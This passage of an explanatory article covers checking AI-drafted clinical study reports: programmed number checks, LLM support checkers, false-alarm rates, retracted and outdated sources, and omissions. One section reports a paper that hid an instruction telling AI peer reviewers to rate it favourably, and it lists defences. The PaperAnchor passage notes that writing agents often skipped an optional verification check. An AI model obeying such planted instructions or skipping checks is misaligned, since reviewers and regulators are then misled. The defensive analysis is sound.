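| 9 of 238 (3.8%) | Yes | No, these are the placebo figures |
| 12 of 240 (5.0%), with a thirteenth patient missing from the data | Yes | Yes |

The wrong denominator passes the first check because the two groups are nearly the same size. Only the comparison with the table catches it.

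### Finding the right cell

*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025), which deals with company disclosure documents such as annual reports, divides the comparison into finding the places where a document reports the same fact and then testing whether the numbers are equal. Testing equality is trivial, but finding the matching places is hard because a clinical study report may contain the number 12 hundreds of times.

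A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the source files is nearly useless for this. In the claims that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, about four in five unsupported numbers were in the AI agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Searching for the value alone accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. It would also accept "12 of 238", since both numbers are in the table.

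Their own program compares the words around a number in the text with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten nearby decoys, which for 0.4583 run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. It certifies the match only if the real value fits its surroundings better than every decoy. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 matches it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and most of the others were traceable too, so a company shouldn't treat an uncertified claim as wrong. The program also skips whole numbers, because they match too many things by chance, so it would not have checked the 12.

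A ledger entry that names the row and column makes this search unnecessary. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) go further and have the AI agent write a short piece of code, called a recipe, for every number it types. The recipe calculates the number from the raw data, and separate software reruns the recipe and compares the result with the text. They tested this on 300 numbers that agents had added or changed while revising papers. Two language models audited the numbers without seeing the recipes and agreed on 13 errors. Rerunning the recipes caught 12 of them, while a search for stored values caught one. Rerunning the recipes also flagged 24 of the 193 numbers marked correct in both audits.

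When people recalculated 122 of the numbers by hand, they found 16 errors, of which the recipes had caught 14. In the other two cases, the recipe's arithmetic was correct, but it calculated the wrong quantity. One recipe used a slightly different denominator, and the other counted 14 data series instead of 12 because it included two variants of series already counted. In the running example, a recipe that ignored the 30-day limit could produce the same kind of error, and the text would still match its result.

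Nguyen and Bagci also planted 138 errors in 24 draft papers to find out when the check should run. When the writing agent could choose whether to run it, an average of 2.96 errors per paper remained, hardly better than the 3.08 with no check. When the software ran the check after every edit and reported the result, none remained, even if the agent had instructions to keep the headline results favourable. Every planted error had a correct recipe beside it, so the check was certain to detect it. The experiment therefore shows that agents correct the errors they learn about, and that at least one agent often didn't run the check when it had the choice. A version that refused faulty edits did no better than the one that reported them, and took more than twice as many steps.

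### MedSci Skills

*Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (Nam, Jeong and Kim, 2026) describes programmed checks for a whole research paper. The authors' open-source toolkit, MedSci Skills, divides the work into 43 packages of instructions and scripts for tasks such as searching the literature, analysing data and drafting. Between stages, the software runs the relevant checks and stops if one fails, because later stages would otherwise treat the faulty file as correct. For example, if the draft gives a wrong patient count, the software stops before checking the paper against reporting guidelines.

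The toolkit also keeps a manifest file with a SHA-256 hash of every input and derived table. A script extracted 136 numerical claims from three demonstration papers. Of these, 74 exactly matched a value in these tables, 48 were rounded or derived versions of table values, and 14 had no match.

One demonstration used a survey of about 5,000 American adults to study obesity and diabetes. Each person took part only once, so the data can't show who will become ill later, but the draft's conclusion used prognostic language. A check for this mismatch stopped the pipeline, and the conclusion now describes only an association.

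Another check on the same paper raised a false alarm. It looks for confounders, which are other factors that could explain an association, and it assumes that the paper's first table groups people by exposure, in this case obesity. This table grouped them by outcome, and the check reported a problem with a factor that the analysis had already adjusted for. A programmed check with a wrong assumption will repeat its false alarm on every run until somebody changes the code.

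Nam and colleagues tested the toolkit by planting 27 defects, one at a time, in otherwise clean files. They also gave a language model the manuscripts with a single general instruction to list every problem.

| Family of checks | Detectors in the toolkit | Defects planted | Found by the detectors | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and patient counts | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
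| Confounding and scope of conclusions | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting guidelines | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Style, review process and analysis code | 4 | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 27 | 27 | 11 |

The same team built the detectors and chose the defects, so the result of 27 out of 27 is mainly evidence that the code works as intended. Nam and colleagues describe the defects as a test suite for known problems, not a sample of real errors. None of the detectors raised its own alarm on the clean files, but nobody has measured how often they raise false alarms on other people's papers.

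The model's score of 11 out of 27 understates its performance. Nine of the defects broke style conventions, such as a limit on dashes, which a general reviewer has no reason to treat as errors. Another five were in the analysis scripts and two in the bibliography file, but the model read only the manuscript. The model found nine of the remaining 11, which a careful reader of the manuscript would probably have called errors. A fairer comparison would give the model all the files and the style rules, and would use more than one model, prompt and run.

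The benchmark also left out fabricated DOIs and wrong author lists, the two defects that matter most for generated citations. The toolkit's detector for them needs a live connection to PubMed or Crossref, and the test ran offline. Nam founded the initiative that develops MedSci Skills, and no independent evaluation has been done yet.

### PROVE

The tables behind a CSR pose a problem that arithmetic can't solve. To check a percentage, a program has to know which cell holds the count and which holds the denominator, and companies label the same row differently. One may write "Any serious adverse event" and another "Subjects with at least one SAE". Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*, use a language model for the labels and ordinary code for the numbers. Their system, PROVE, checks a trial's tables, figures and listings as follows:

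1. Software extracts the cells from the Word files and records where each one came from.
2. The language model matches each label to a standard concept, such as "patients with a serious adverse event".
3. Code links related values, for example the number of patients in the safety analysis wherever it appears.
4. Code recalculates percentages and totals and compares the linked values. The number of patients with serious events, for instance, can't exceed the number with any adverse event.
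5. The system reports each discrepancy with the expected value, the observed value and the location.

The model labels rows but doesn't check whether the numbers are correct. If it mislabels a row, the code may apply the wrong test or none at all. A company that doesn't allow language models can switch the model off and match the labels by other means. Claim-locked reporting divides the work in a similar way.

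Lu and colleagues simulated ten complete sets of outputs from a lung cancer trial, from invented patient records through SDTM and ADaM to the final tables. They kept a clean copy of each set and planted 15 random errors in another. Seven biostatisticians each reviewed one set. When the labels used the system's own vocabulary, every version of PROVE scored perfectly. The researchers then reworded some of the labels without changing their meaning and compared four ways of matching them. Exact matching requires the same words, fuzzy matching allows small spelling differences, embedding matching compares numerical representations of meaning, and the fourth method used GPT-5.2.

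| Method, with reworded labels | Share of planted errors found, mean (range) | Share of flags that were correct, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.527 (0.385–0.667) | 0.986 |
| Fuzzy matching | 0.588 (0.462–0.750) | 0.988 |
| Embedding matching | 0.527 (0.385–0.667) | 0.986 |
| Language model | 0.993 (0.929–1.000) | 1.000 |
| Biostatisticians | 0.467 (0.200–0.667) | 0.526 |

All four automatic methods ran the same numerical tests, so the rise in recall from 0.588 to 0.993 came from differences in how they read the table labels. The version that used the model missed only one error in the ten sets. Most of the errors the other versions missed, such as a mean outside its own range, could be detected only by recognising a statistic or connecting two tables. Embeddings did no better than exact matching, perhaps because table labels are short and full of abbreviations.

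The human result is weak evidence of how well ordinary quality control works. Lu and colleagues required the biostatisticians to spend at least 15 minutes on the review and encouraged them to continue for up to another 45. The reviewers could write code in R or SAS but not use AI. An hour is little time for a full set of trial outputs, and companies normally add independent programming. The scoring was also strict, because a reviewer who marked a suspicious value next to the planted one got no credit. The result does show that a hurried expert can miss half the arithmetic errors in a set of tables, which is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to code.

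The planted errors also came only from classes that PROVE already had rules for, so its recall of 0.993 applies only to those classes. Its recall for all errors in real tables could be much lower. A biostatistician might notice an implausible dose or a badly chosen population that no rule covers, but the test contained no such errors. Real tables would also contain merged cells and unusual footnotes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to add rules based on companies' quality control records and published corrections.

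### What real corrections look like

Some of the published corrections that Lu and colleagues cite concern sotorasib, Amgen's lung cancer drug. Before a meeting of outside advisers in October 2023, both the FDA and Amgen issued corrections to their briefing documents. The FDA made 21 corrections (FDA, 2023), of which only three changed a date or a number and most changed the wording. Six added "potential" or "potentially", mainly to statements that the trial had departed from its rules for reading scans, and two removed a reference to public "enthusiasm" for the drug. The original sentences could have had the wrong emphasis even if every number in them was correct.

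Causal wording raises the same difficulty. "Twelve of 240 patients on the drug had a serious adverse event" and "the drug caused serious adverse events in 12 of 240 patients" contain the same figures, so both pass a comparison with the table. A program can search for words such as "caused", as MedSci Skills does for prognostic terms, but the search will miss paraphrases and flag sentences that only discuss the forbidden claim. When Nam and colleagues ran their toolkit on their own article, the check for prognostic language flagged the passage explaining what it detects.

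A program can detect missing content only if someone has listed it as required. One of FDA's corrections added a sentence telling the advisers that they wouldn't have to give an opinion on a separate study comparing doses. A standard checklist probably wouldn't include such a statement.

Consistency checks also miss errors that appear in every copy. In FDA's document, a timeline and a table both gave 25 March 2021 as the date when patients in the comparison group could start switching to sotorasib. The correct date was 10 March. A program comparing the timeline with the table would have found no discrepancy, and only a check against an earlier record could have found the error.

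Amgen (2023) corrected the hazard ratio in a supplementary survival analysis from 0.920 to 0.889 after updating its data on when patients' cancers had progressed. The hazard ratio compares the rate of death between the groups. Text that quoted 0.920 would have matched the original table exactly, even though the underlying data were wrong. Amgen wrote that the change was minor and didn't affect its conclusions.

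## Checks done by language models

Ordinary code can compare "12 of 240" with a table cell, but it can't determine whether the table justifies the phrase "no meaningful difference in serious adverse events". That takes a support check, a judgement of whether a source backs a claim. Language models can make these judgements far faster than people, but they get some wrong. Before a company relies on a model, it needs to know how often the model is wrong and on what kinds of claim.

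### Four steps

In most automated support checks, software splits the text into claims and fetches the source passage for each. A language model then judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it, and the software combines the verdicts. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. It checked generated biographies against Wikipedia and reported the percentage of facts that were supported. MiniCheck followed in 2024 with a small model, trained only for the judging step, that came close to GPT-4's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. Both dealt mainly with general text rather than trial data.

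Suppose the draft CSR for the running example says "There was no meaningful difference in serious adverse events between the drug (5.0%) and placebo (3.8%)". Each step can go wrong:

1. **Splitting.** The sentence contains two rates and a comparison. If the software treats the comparison as a remark and drops it, nobody checks the one part that needs judgement. Splitting can also create claims that nobody made. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, give the example of a hospital summary that listed several tests and then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The software produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye.
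2. **Fetching.** A search may return the table of severe events, or the right row without its footnote. Extra passages don't always help either. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, found that passages from PubMed helped models judge claims close to the research literature but could distract them on broader public-health claims.
3. **Judging.** The row gives 12 of 240 and 9 of 238. A model may answer "supports" because 5.0% and 3.8% look close, or "contradicts" because 12 is more than 9. The right answer is "silent". Whether a difference is meaningful depends on how large an increase would matter to patients and doctors, and the counts don't settle that.
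4. **Combining.** Two of the three claims have support, so a percentage score gives the sentence 67%. Some systems also pass a claim if any one of its sources supports it. An outdated interim table with six patients in each group could then be enough to pass the comparison, whatever the final table shows.

A language model may correctly judge that a source supports a claim even when the source isn't good enough evidence. For example, a letter about two patients may fully support a statement that they tolerated the drug well. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats the source's adequacy as a separate question, which depends on the study's design, date and population.

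### Measures for the draft and for the checker

Citation precision and citation recall describe a draft:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{\text{citations that support their claim}}{\text{all citations}}$$

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{claims that their citations fully support}}{\text{all claims that need a source}}$$

Suppose a slide makes ten claims, eight of them have one citation each, and six of those citations support their claims. Precision is 6 of 8, or 75%, and recall is 6 of 10, or 60%. Recall is lower because it also counts the two claims without a citation.

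Sensitivity and specificity describe the checker:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{unsupported claims that the checker flags}}{\text{all unsupported claims}}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{supported claims that the checker passes}}{\text{all supported claims}}$$

Some papers treat "supported" as the positive result, which swaps the two numbers. Anyone comparing products should ask each vendor which convention it uses.

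### Forty unsupported claims among 2,000

Suppose the trial's report contains 2,000 statements, of which 40 are unsupported, and a company runs a checker with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The checker catches 36 of the 40 and misses 4. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 1,960 supported statements, which makes 98 false alarms. The reviewer gets 134 flags, and about 27% of them are right:

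$$\frac{36}{36 + 98} \approx 0.27$$

The checker hasn't done badly. Its false alarms outnumber its catches because there are 49 supported statements for every unsupported one. If the drafting improves and the checker stays the same, the share of correct flags falls further:

| Unsupported statements, of 2,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
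| 200 | 180 | 20 | 90 | 67% |
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 98 | 27% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 99 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | about 100 | 8% |

The checker would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half its flags to be right if 40 statements were unsupported, and about 99.5% if 10 were.

The flags are still useful. The reviewer can start with the 134 flagged statements instead of all 2,000, and only about one in 470 of the 1,866 that the checker passed is unsupported, compared with one in 50 before the check. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, because the checker is right on 94.9% of the statements, while a program that passed every statement would be right on 98% without finding any of the unsupported ones.

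An audit of real guidelines produced a similar share of false alarms. For *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a small checking model at the US National Library of Medicine and ran it on about 57,000 pairs of a guideline statement and the article it cited. The model flagged about 2,700 pairs in which the article seemed to contradict the statement. Two reviewers examined 100 of these flags and upheld 32. The other 68 came from badly extracted claims, evidence missing from the abstract, model errors and other causes. In one of the upheld cases, a guideline said that leg exercises before a knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited trial had found no lasting benefit over those weeks.

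The audit didn't measure the model's sensitivity, because nobody reviewed a sample of the pairs the model passed. The audit also flagged only contradictions. For roughly another 41% of pairs, the model classified the abstract as neither supporting nor contradicting the statement. A company that wanted to review every unsupported claim would have had about 26,000 flags instead of 2,700.

### SourceCheckup

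*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known medical test of this kind. The team asked seven language models 800 medical questions and used software to check about 58,000 statement–source pairs. Depending on the model, 50–90% of the answers contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported. Newer models may do better than the older ones tested here, but later tests of generated citations show that the problem persists.

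Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the checker in more detail in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, an earlier version with five models and 1,200 questions. GPT-4 wrote each question from a web page, split the answers into statements and judged every statement against every source in the same answer. A statement passed if at least one of those sources supported it. This rule is generous, because a statement with the wrong link attached could still pass if another link in the answer supported it.

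Three doctors judged 284 of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with each doctor on 81–88% of pairs, and the doctors agreed with each other on 83–88%, so GPT-4 was about as good at this task as one more doctor would have been. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority verdict on 88.0% of pairs, but this isn't quite comparable with the doctors' average agreement with each other, which was 85.2%. Individual doctors agreed with the majority on 90–95% of pairs, although each doctor's own verdict counted towards that majority.

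Doctors also reviewed 110 statements by GPT-4 with search that the checker had flagged as unsupported, and agreed with 105 of the flags (95%). The share of correct flags depends on how common unsupported statements are, so it may differ on a company's own reports. About 31% of the statements in that test were unsupported. At that level, the hypothetical checker with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would be right in about 89% of its flags, compared with 27% on the report with 40 unsupported statements.

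### VeriFact

VeriFact compares statements with one patient's records, rather than with web pages as SourceCheckup does. This is closer to checking a CSR, because the sources are private, repetitive and full of abbreviations. Chung and colleagues developed it at Stanford to check the part of a discharge summary that describes a patient's time in hospital. The software splits both the summary and the earlier clinical notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 relevant ones from the notes. Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model, then labels the summary statement "Supported" if the notes fully back it, "Not Supported" if they contradict it or only partly support it, or "Not Addressed" if they don't mention the matter.

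The test used records of 100 patients, each with one summary by a clinician and one by the same Llama model. The summaries were split into 13,290 statements, either whole sentences or shorter claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, one clinician would need about 80 hours to check the 2,000 statements in the invented report. The labels are public in PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026), so developers can test newer checkers on them.

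| Generated summaries | Clinicians' agreement with each other | VeriFact's best agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

As with SourceCheckup, the evidence shows that VeriFact performs about as well as one clinician, at least on generated text. Chung and colleagues suggest that it exceeds the average clinician's ability, because it agreed with the clinicians' consensus 92.7% of the time, while clinicians agreed with each other 88.5% of the time. But the first figure is for sentences and the second is for short claims. The consensus also removes many individual mistakes, so a clinician would probably agree with it more often than with a single colleague. On human-written summaries, VeriFact's agreement was about 79%, even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts, because the clinicians who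 wrote them had drawn on conversations and records that the software didn't have. A checker would have the same difficulty if a medical writer added something from a meeting with the sponsor's physician.

The clinicians disagreed most about the statements that matter most to a reviewer. When at least one of them chose "Not Supported", agreement was only 31–34%. The figure is low partly because it excludes every statement that all three rated "Supported". But a two-to-one split gives agreement of a third, so the clinicians seem rarely to have been unanimous that a statement lacked support. This makes a checker's sensitivity hard to measure. If experts can't agree on which 40 of the 2,000 statements are unsupported, nobody can say with confidence that a checker caught 36 of them.

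VeriFact also treats everything in the notes as true, so a wrong diagnosis copied from an old note counts as evidence. The software doesn't look for important facts that the summary leaves out. The model that judged the generated summaries had also written them, so it may have passed some of its own misreadings.

### Agreement between experts as a ceiling

A test can't show that a checker is more accurate than the labels used as the answer key. If two experts disagree about one claim in ten, a checker that differs from one of them on one claim in ten may be making no more mistakes than they do. Agreement between experts therefore sets a practical ceiling on the checker's score, and several tests from 2026 suggest that models now score close to it.

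Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes from four clinical guidelines and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether the quotations supported the claims. On a sample of 70 cases, Cohen's kappa was 0.85 between two of the researchers, and 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each of them. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.79 with the majority verdict of three senior medical experts on 200 claim-reference pairs. Its precision was 87.3%. If that refers to "supported" verdicts, as seems likely, about one in eight of the claims it passed were not supported.

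The results still depend on which model is the judge. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the check with two other models, those models' agreement with DeepSeek was 0.79 and 0.65. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied widely between tasks, scoring rules and models.

Scores are lower on larger public datasets. Jin and colleagues combined five datasets into 14,274 claim-article pairs. Large models, including GPT-5, gave the expected verdict on only 72–74%, and the researchers' own small model did equally well. Problems with the claims and expected verdicts may account for much of the shortfall. When two reviewers examined 200 of the small model's apparent errors, they found that in 139 the model's answer was also acceptable or the claim was faulty. In *DeepFact* (2026), a new checker's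 verdicts differed from the published labels on 29 of 188 claims from one scientific dataset and 90 of 200 from a set of expert questions. Some of these differences are presumably the checker's mistakes, but some of the labels are almost certainly wrong too.

People also differ in how they label such pairs. In a separate sample of 100 pairs, Jin and colleagues' three annotators individually matched the consensus they later reached together on 73, 75 and 78 pairs, while a panel of language models matched it on 87. The sample included only pairs that had passed a filter for agreement among the models, so it probably favoured the panel.

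Public datasets are therefore too rough to distinguish a specificity of 90% from one of 95%. In the invented report, those rates would produce 196 and 98 false alarms. A company would have to test the checker on its own documents, including many unsupported claims. If it used only 40 such claims and the checker caught 36, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 76% to 97%.

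### Partial support

Results can change greatly depending on whether a checker accepts partly supported claims. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 gave an exact quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. A checker that accepted partial support would have passed 97.7%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3% for full support.

Most of the partly supported claims added a detail that was not in the quotation. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, but the quotation covered only the dose and purpose, not the timing. Less often, a claim strengthened a recommendation from "should" to "must", extended it to more patients, or presented an association as a cause. A regulator could question any of these changes in a CSR. A strict checker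 should fail such claims and identify the unsupported part so that the writer can add a source or cut the words.

### Sources that the judge can't fully read

Missing evidence is often elsewhere in the same source. When a claim was only partly supported, Zhang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model look for the missing evidence in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. Including that text raised the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The same model also decided what counted as support, so 85.1% may be too high. The gap is still large enough to show that a judge who sees only a short quotation will report many problems that a reader of the whole document would not.

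Paywalls and length limits cause the same false alarms. In the earlier SourceCheckup study, 3–7% of the working links led to paywalled sites, where software may retrieve only an abstract. Wu and colleagues also excluded pages too long for GPT-4, about 1% of the total. Med-V1 reads only titles and abstracts, and the fact check in *Cited but Not Verified* may have used shortened pages. A judge that sees only part of a source can correctly answer "silent" about a claim that the full source supports, so a checker should record "source incomplete" as a separate result. Drug companies can avoid much of the problem because they usually hold the full text of the papers they cite.

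### Tables

Language models still misread tables. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) reports that models from several families cited wrong cell values, whatever the table's file format. Larger models within a family tended to make fewer such errors. According to *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026), models were good at finding a number in clinical text, but most were much worse at comparing or combining several numbers. Checking "Pneumonia was the most common serious event" requires comparing the values in a whole column, whereas "Twelve patients on the drug had a serious adverse event" can be checked against one cell.

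*SciClaimEval* (2026) tested whether a model uses the table when it checks a claim. It paired each original table with a version that had different cell values, which also changed the correct verdict. OpenAI's o4-mini had an F1 score of 83–87% on single items but judged both versions correctly in only 68–73% of pairs. A pair failed if, for example, the model accepted a claim that the altered table no longer supported. A company could run the same test on SAE-001, once with 12 in the cell and once with 13, but ordinary code is more reliable for checking plain numbers like these.

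### Negation and inference

The published evidence on negation is limited but mildly encouraging. *Encoded but Not Routed* (2026) examined a few claims about tables, such as one that a method did "not obtain the most preference". A small model handled the negative claims correctly, but a simpler classifier trained on the model's internal signals did not.

A claim such as "no meaningful difference" is harder to check because checking it also requires knowing what kind of evidence could establish it. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models, all now old, short clinical descriptions and trial results and asked whether a statement followed from them. The models tended to treat improvement after treatment as proof that the drug worked, even without a comparison group. They also confused how often an adverse event occurred with how severe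 it was. Their average accuracy on this task was 25%, although they correctly answered 92% of direct questions about the same principles. A checker might therefore do better with a specific question, such as "Does this source compare the drug with placebo?", than with a general request to judge the claim.

The 25% score is probably too low. Each task had only ten examples, and the answer key is open to dispute. In the key, a list of adverse events contradicts the statement "the treatment was effective". The paper defines a contradiction as two statements that can't both be true, but a drug can have side effects and still work. A model that gave the more defensible answer, "neutral", would presumably have been marked wrong.

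### Wording and repeated runs

A model used as a judge should ignore changes of wording that don't affect the meaning. In *BIOME-Bench* (2025), Qwen3-32B gave faithful rewrites of reference answers an average of 4.89 out of 5, and scored them much lower after the researchers swapped key molecules or relationships. This suggests that the model handles paraphrase well. But a swapped molecule is an obvious error, and the test doesn't show whether the model would detect a subtler change, such as "similar" becoming "equivalent".

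The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) uses a judge instructed to accept 4.8 as a match for 5 and not to let an unverifiable side clause override a supported main claim. *SciLens* (2026) instructs its software to apply a strict standard to exact numbers and limits of scope. If a draft said that 4.8% of patients on the drug had a serious adverse event but the table gave 5.0%, a judge could pass the sentence under the lenient instructions and should fail it under the strict ones. The claim ledger therefore needs to store the instructions along with the model's version.

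A model can also give different verdicts when the same check is repeated. In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two biomedical answers and ran each comparison three times. An 8-billion-parameter model was right on some runs and wrong on others in about 8% of comparisons, and in about 5% after further training. Taking the majority verdict from three runs, as Zhang and colleagues did, helps in such cases, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Jullien and colleagues' models usually repeated their mistakes, giving the same answer in 87% of repeated runs on average. De Oliveira and colleagues also counted replies from which software could not extract a verdict. A checking program has to send those claims to a person, because if it looks only for the word "unsupported", it will pass every claim without a readable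 verdict.

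## What a tool's own citations cannot show

Even when a checker correctly confirms that every source cited in a draft exists and backs its claim, the draft can still mislead readers if a source is unsound or if the model left out evidence they needed. The model may also have written a claim from memory and found a source for it afterwards.

### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers whose findings they no longer consider reliable, for example because somebody fabricated the data. The text usually stays online with a notice attached, so a claim taken from the paper still matches its source, and a checker that reads only the text will pass it.

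In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested three chatbots on 93 retracted stem cell papers. For each paper, they asked the chatbots which study had reached its conclusion. An ideal answer would have named the paper and mentioned the retraction.

| Chatbot | Based its answer on a retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
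| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

ChatGPT-4o gave no warning in 28 of the 74 answers it based on retracted papers, and Grok 3 gave none in 37 of 69. DeepSeek-V3 avoided retracted papers only because it rarely found the right paper and usually made one up. None of the three described any of 20 sound papers as retracted. Because the questions targeted retracted papers, the test doesn't show how often such papers turn up in ordinary work.

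Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, ran tests that were closer to ordinary use. They asked nine free tools for overviews of the topics of 15 retracted papers, then asked about each paper directly. Depending on the tool, the overviews included the retracted paper without a warning for 2 to 8 of the 15 topics. ChatGPT 5 did best, but it answered all five questions correctly for only 8 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which their developers market for research, didn't answer all five correctly for any paper. The researchers ran these tests between June and September 2025, and newer versions may do better.

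A program can check whether any cited paper has been retracted by looking each one up in the Retraction Watch database, where Labenbacher and colleagues got the papers for their study, so a company doesn't need to rely on the model for this. The company should repeat the lookup just before submission, since a journal may retract a paper after the writer has cited it.

### Outdated sources and missing foundations

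A superseded paper is harder to detect because nobody may have marked it as superseded. Suppose a journal publishes the trial from the running example with 12 of 240 patients, and a later paper adds the thirteenth. The first paper still supports "12 of 240", and a search may well return it first. The software needs a record of which source replaced which, like the one in *EviLedger*.

A source can also rest on papers that don't exist. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports the *Lancet* auditors' concern that guidelines often rest on review articles, where fabricated references were most common. A company could then quote a guideline accurately without any real evidence behind the claim. A fabricated reference could change a review's conclusion if it is among the studies the review combines, whereas one in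 the introduction to a trial report doesn't affect the trial's results.

An extreme example is a systematic review of small language models in healthcare, which a journal retracted in September 2026. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Khalpey, King and Abraham, 2026), 25 of the 35 studies in the review matched no identifiable publication, and its tables labelled them "[Placeholder]". The authors accepted these findings but wanted to correct the review instead of retracting it. Before the retraction, a sentence stating that "a review of 35 studies" had reached some conclusion would have passed a support check. Looking up the 35 studies would have exposed the problem, but a checker that stops at the cited source would not look them up.

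### Instructions hidden in a source

Somebody may also tamper with a source. The hash in the claim ledger reveals changes made after the writer used the file, but not problems that were already there. Language models have created a new problem of this kind. A model receives both sources and instructions as text, so a document can contain instructions on what the model should conclude, and a human reader is unlikely to notice them.

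Retraction Watch reports that a paper in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* contained a hidden instruction to AI peer reviewers to assess it favourably, and that the publisher has since retracted it. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found the instruction in a preprint while looking for such cases. In medical writing, a similar instruction could lead an AI checker to pass a claim that the paper doesn't support. The risk is greatest with external papers and web pages, and much lower with the sponsor's own tables.

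Several defences reduce this risk, though none removes it:

- Developers can train models to treat retrieved documents as material to read and never as orders.
- Software can compare the text it extracts from a file with what a person sees on the page, and send any difference to a reviewer.
- A checker that can only return a verdict, with no power to edit the draft or the ledger, can do less damage if an instruction does get through.
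- Checking each source separately keeps an instruction in one paper from affecting the verdict on another.
- Ordinary code that compares "12 of 240" with a table cell doesn't follow instructions in the text at all.

### A supported summary that misleads

Suppose the invented trial also measured liver enzymes, which rise in the blood when something damages the liver. Ten of the 240 patients on the drug (4.2%) had a marked rise, compared with 1 of 238 on placebo (0.4%). The investigators judged none of these rises serious. A model then drafts this safety summary:

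> Serious adverse events occurred in 12 of 240 patients (5.0%) on the drug and in 9 of 238 patients (3.8%) on placebo. The most common adverse event was headache, in 31 patients (12.9%) on the drug and 29 (12.2%) on placebo. Most adverse events were mild, and no patient died.

Every statement matches a table, so citation precision and citation recall are both 100%. The ledger shows an approval for each claim. But the draft omits the liver result, so a doctor who reads the summary has no reason to test patients' livers. The ledger has no entry for that result, so checking the entries one by one will never reveal the omission.

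### How much AI summaries leave out

Omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations in AI summaries of patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors gave feedback on 147 summaries and reported missing information more often than hallucinations. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) give the counts in *OmitEHR* as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. They also cite a study of GPT-4, an older model, in which 47% of emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations.

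People leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries better than clinician-written ones at avoiding omissions. This may be partly because the AI summaries included more. Only 40.5% of ratings agreed that they contained nothing superfluous, compared with 91.9% for the clinicians' summaries. Readers of a long draft can still miss a harm that is mentioned only briefly, many pages in.

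The evidence on summaries of trials is more limited. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three models write 1,800 summaries of 200 completed trials, and one annotator scored 51 of them. Those 51 averaged 2.71 out of 3 for balance between favourable and unfavourable findings. Williams reads this as a tendency to present results favourably, but an average that high means at least 36 of the 51 got full marks. The models also received no separate field for adverse events, so the test shows little about whether they would leave out a harm reported in their input.

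In *Summarizing clinical evidence utilizing large language models for cancer treatments*, experts who reviewed AI-written evidence summaries often complained of missing safety information. One summary of a drug combination for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, left out PERSEUS, a key trial of that combination in those patients, but included a trial of patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment.

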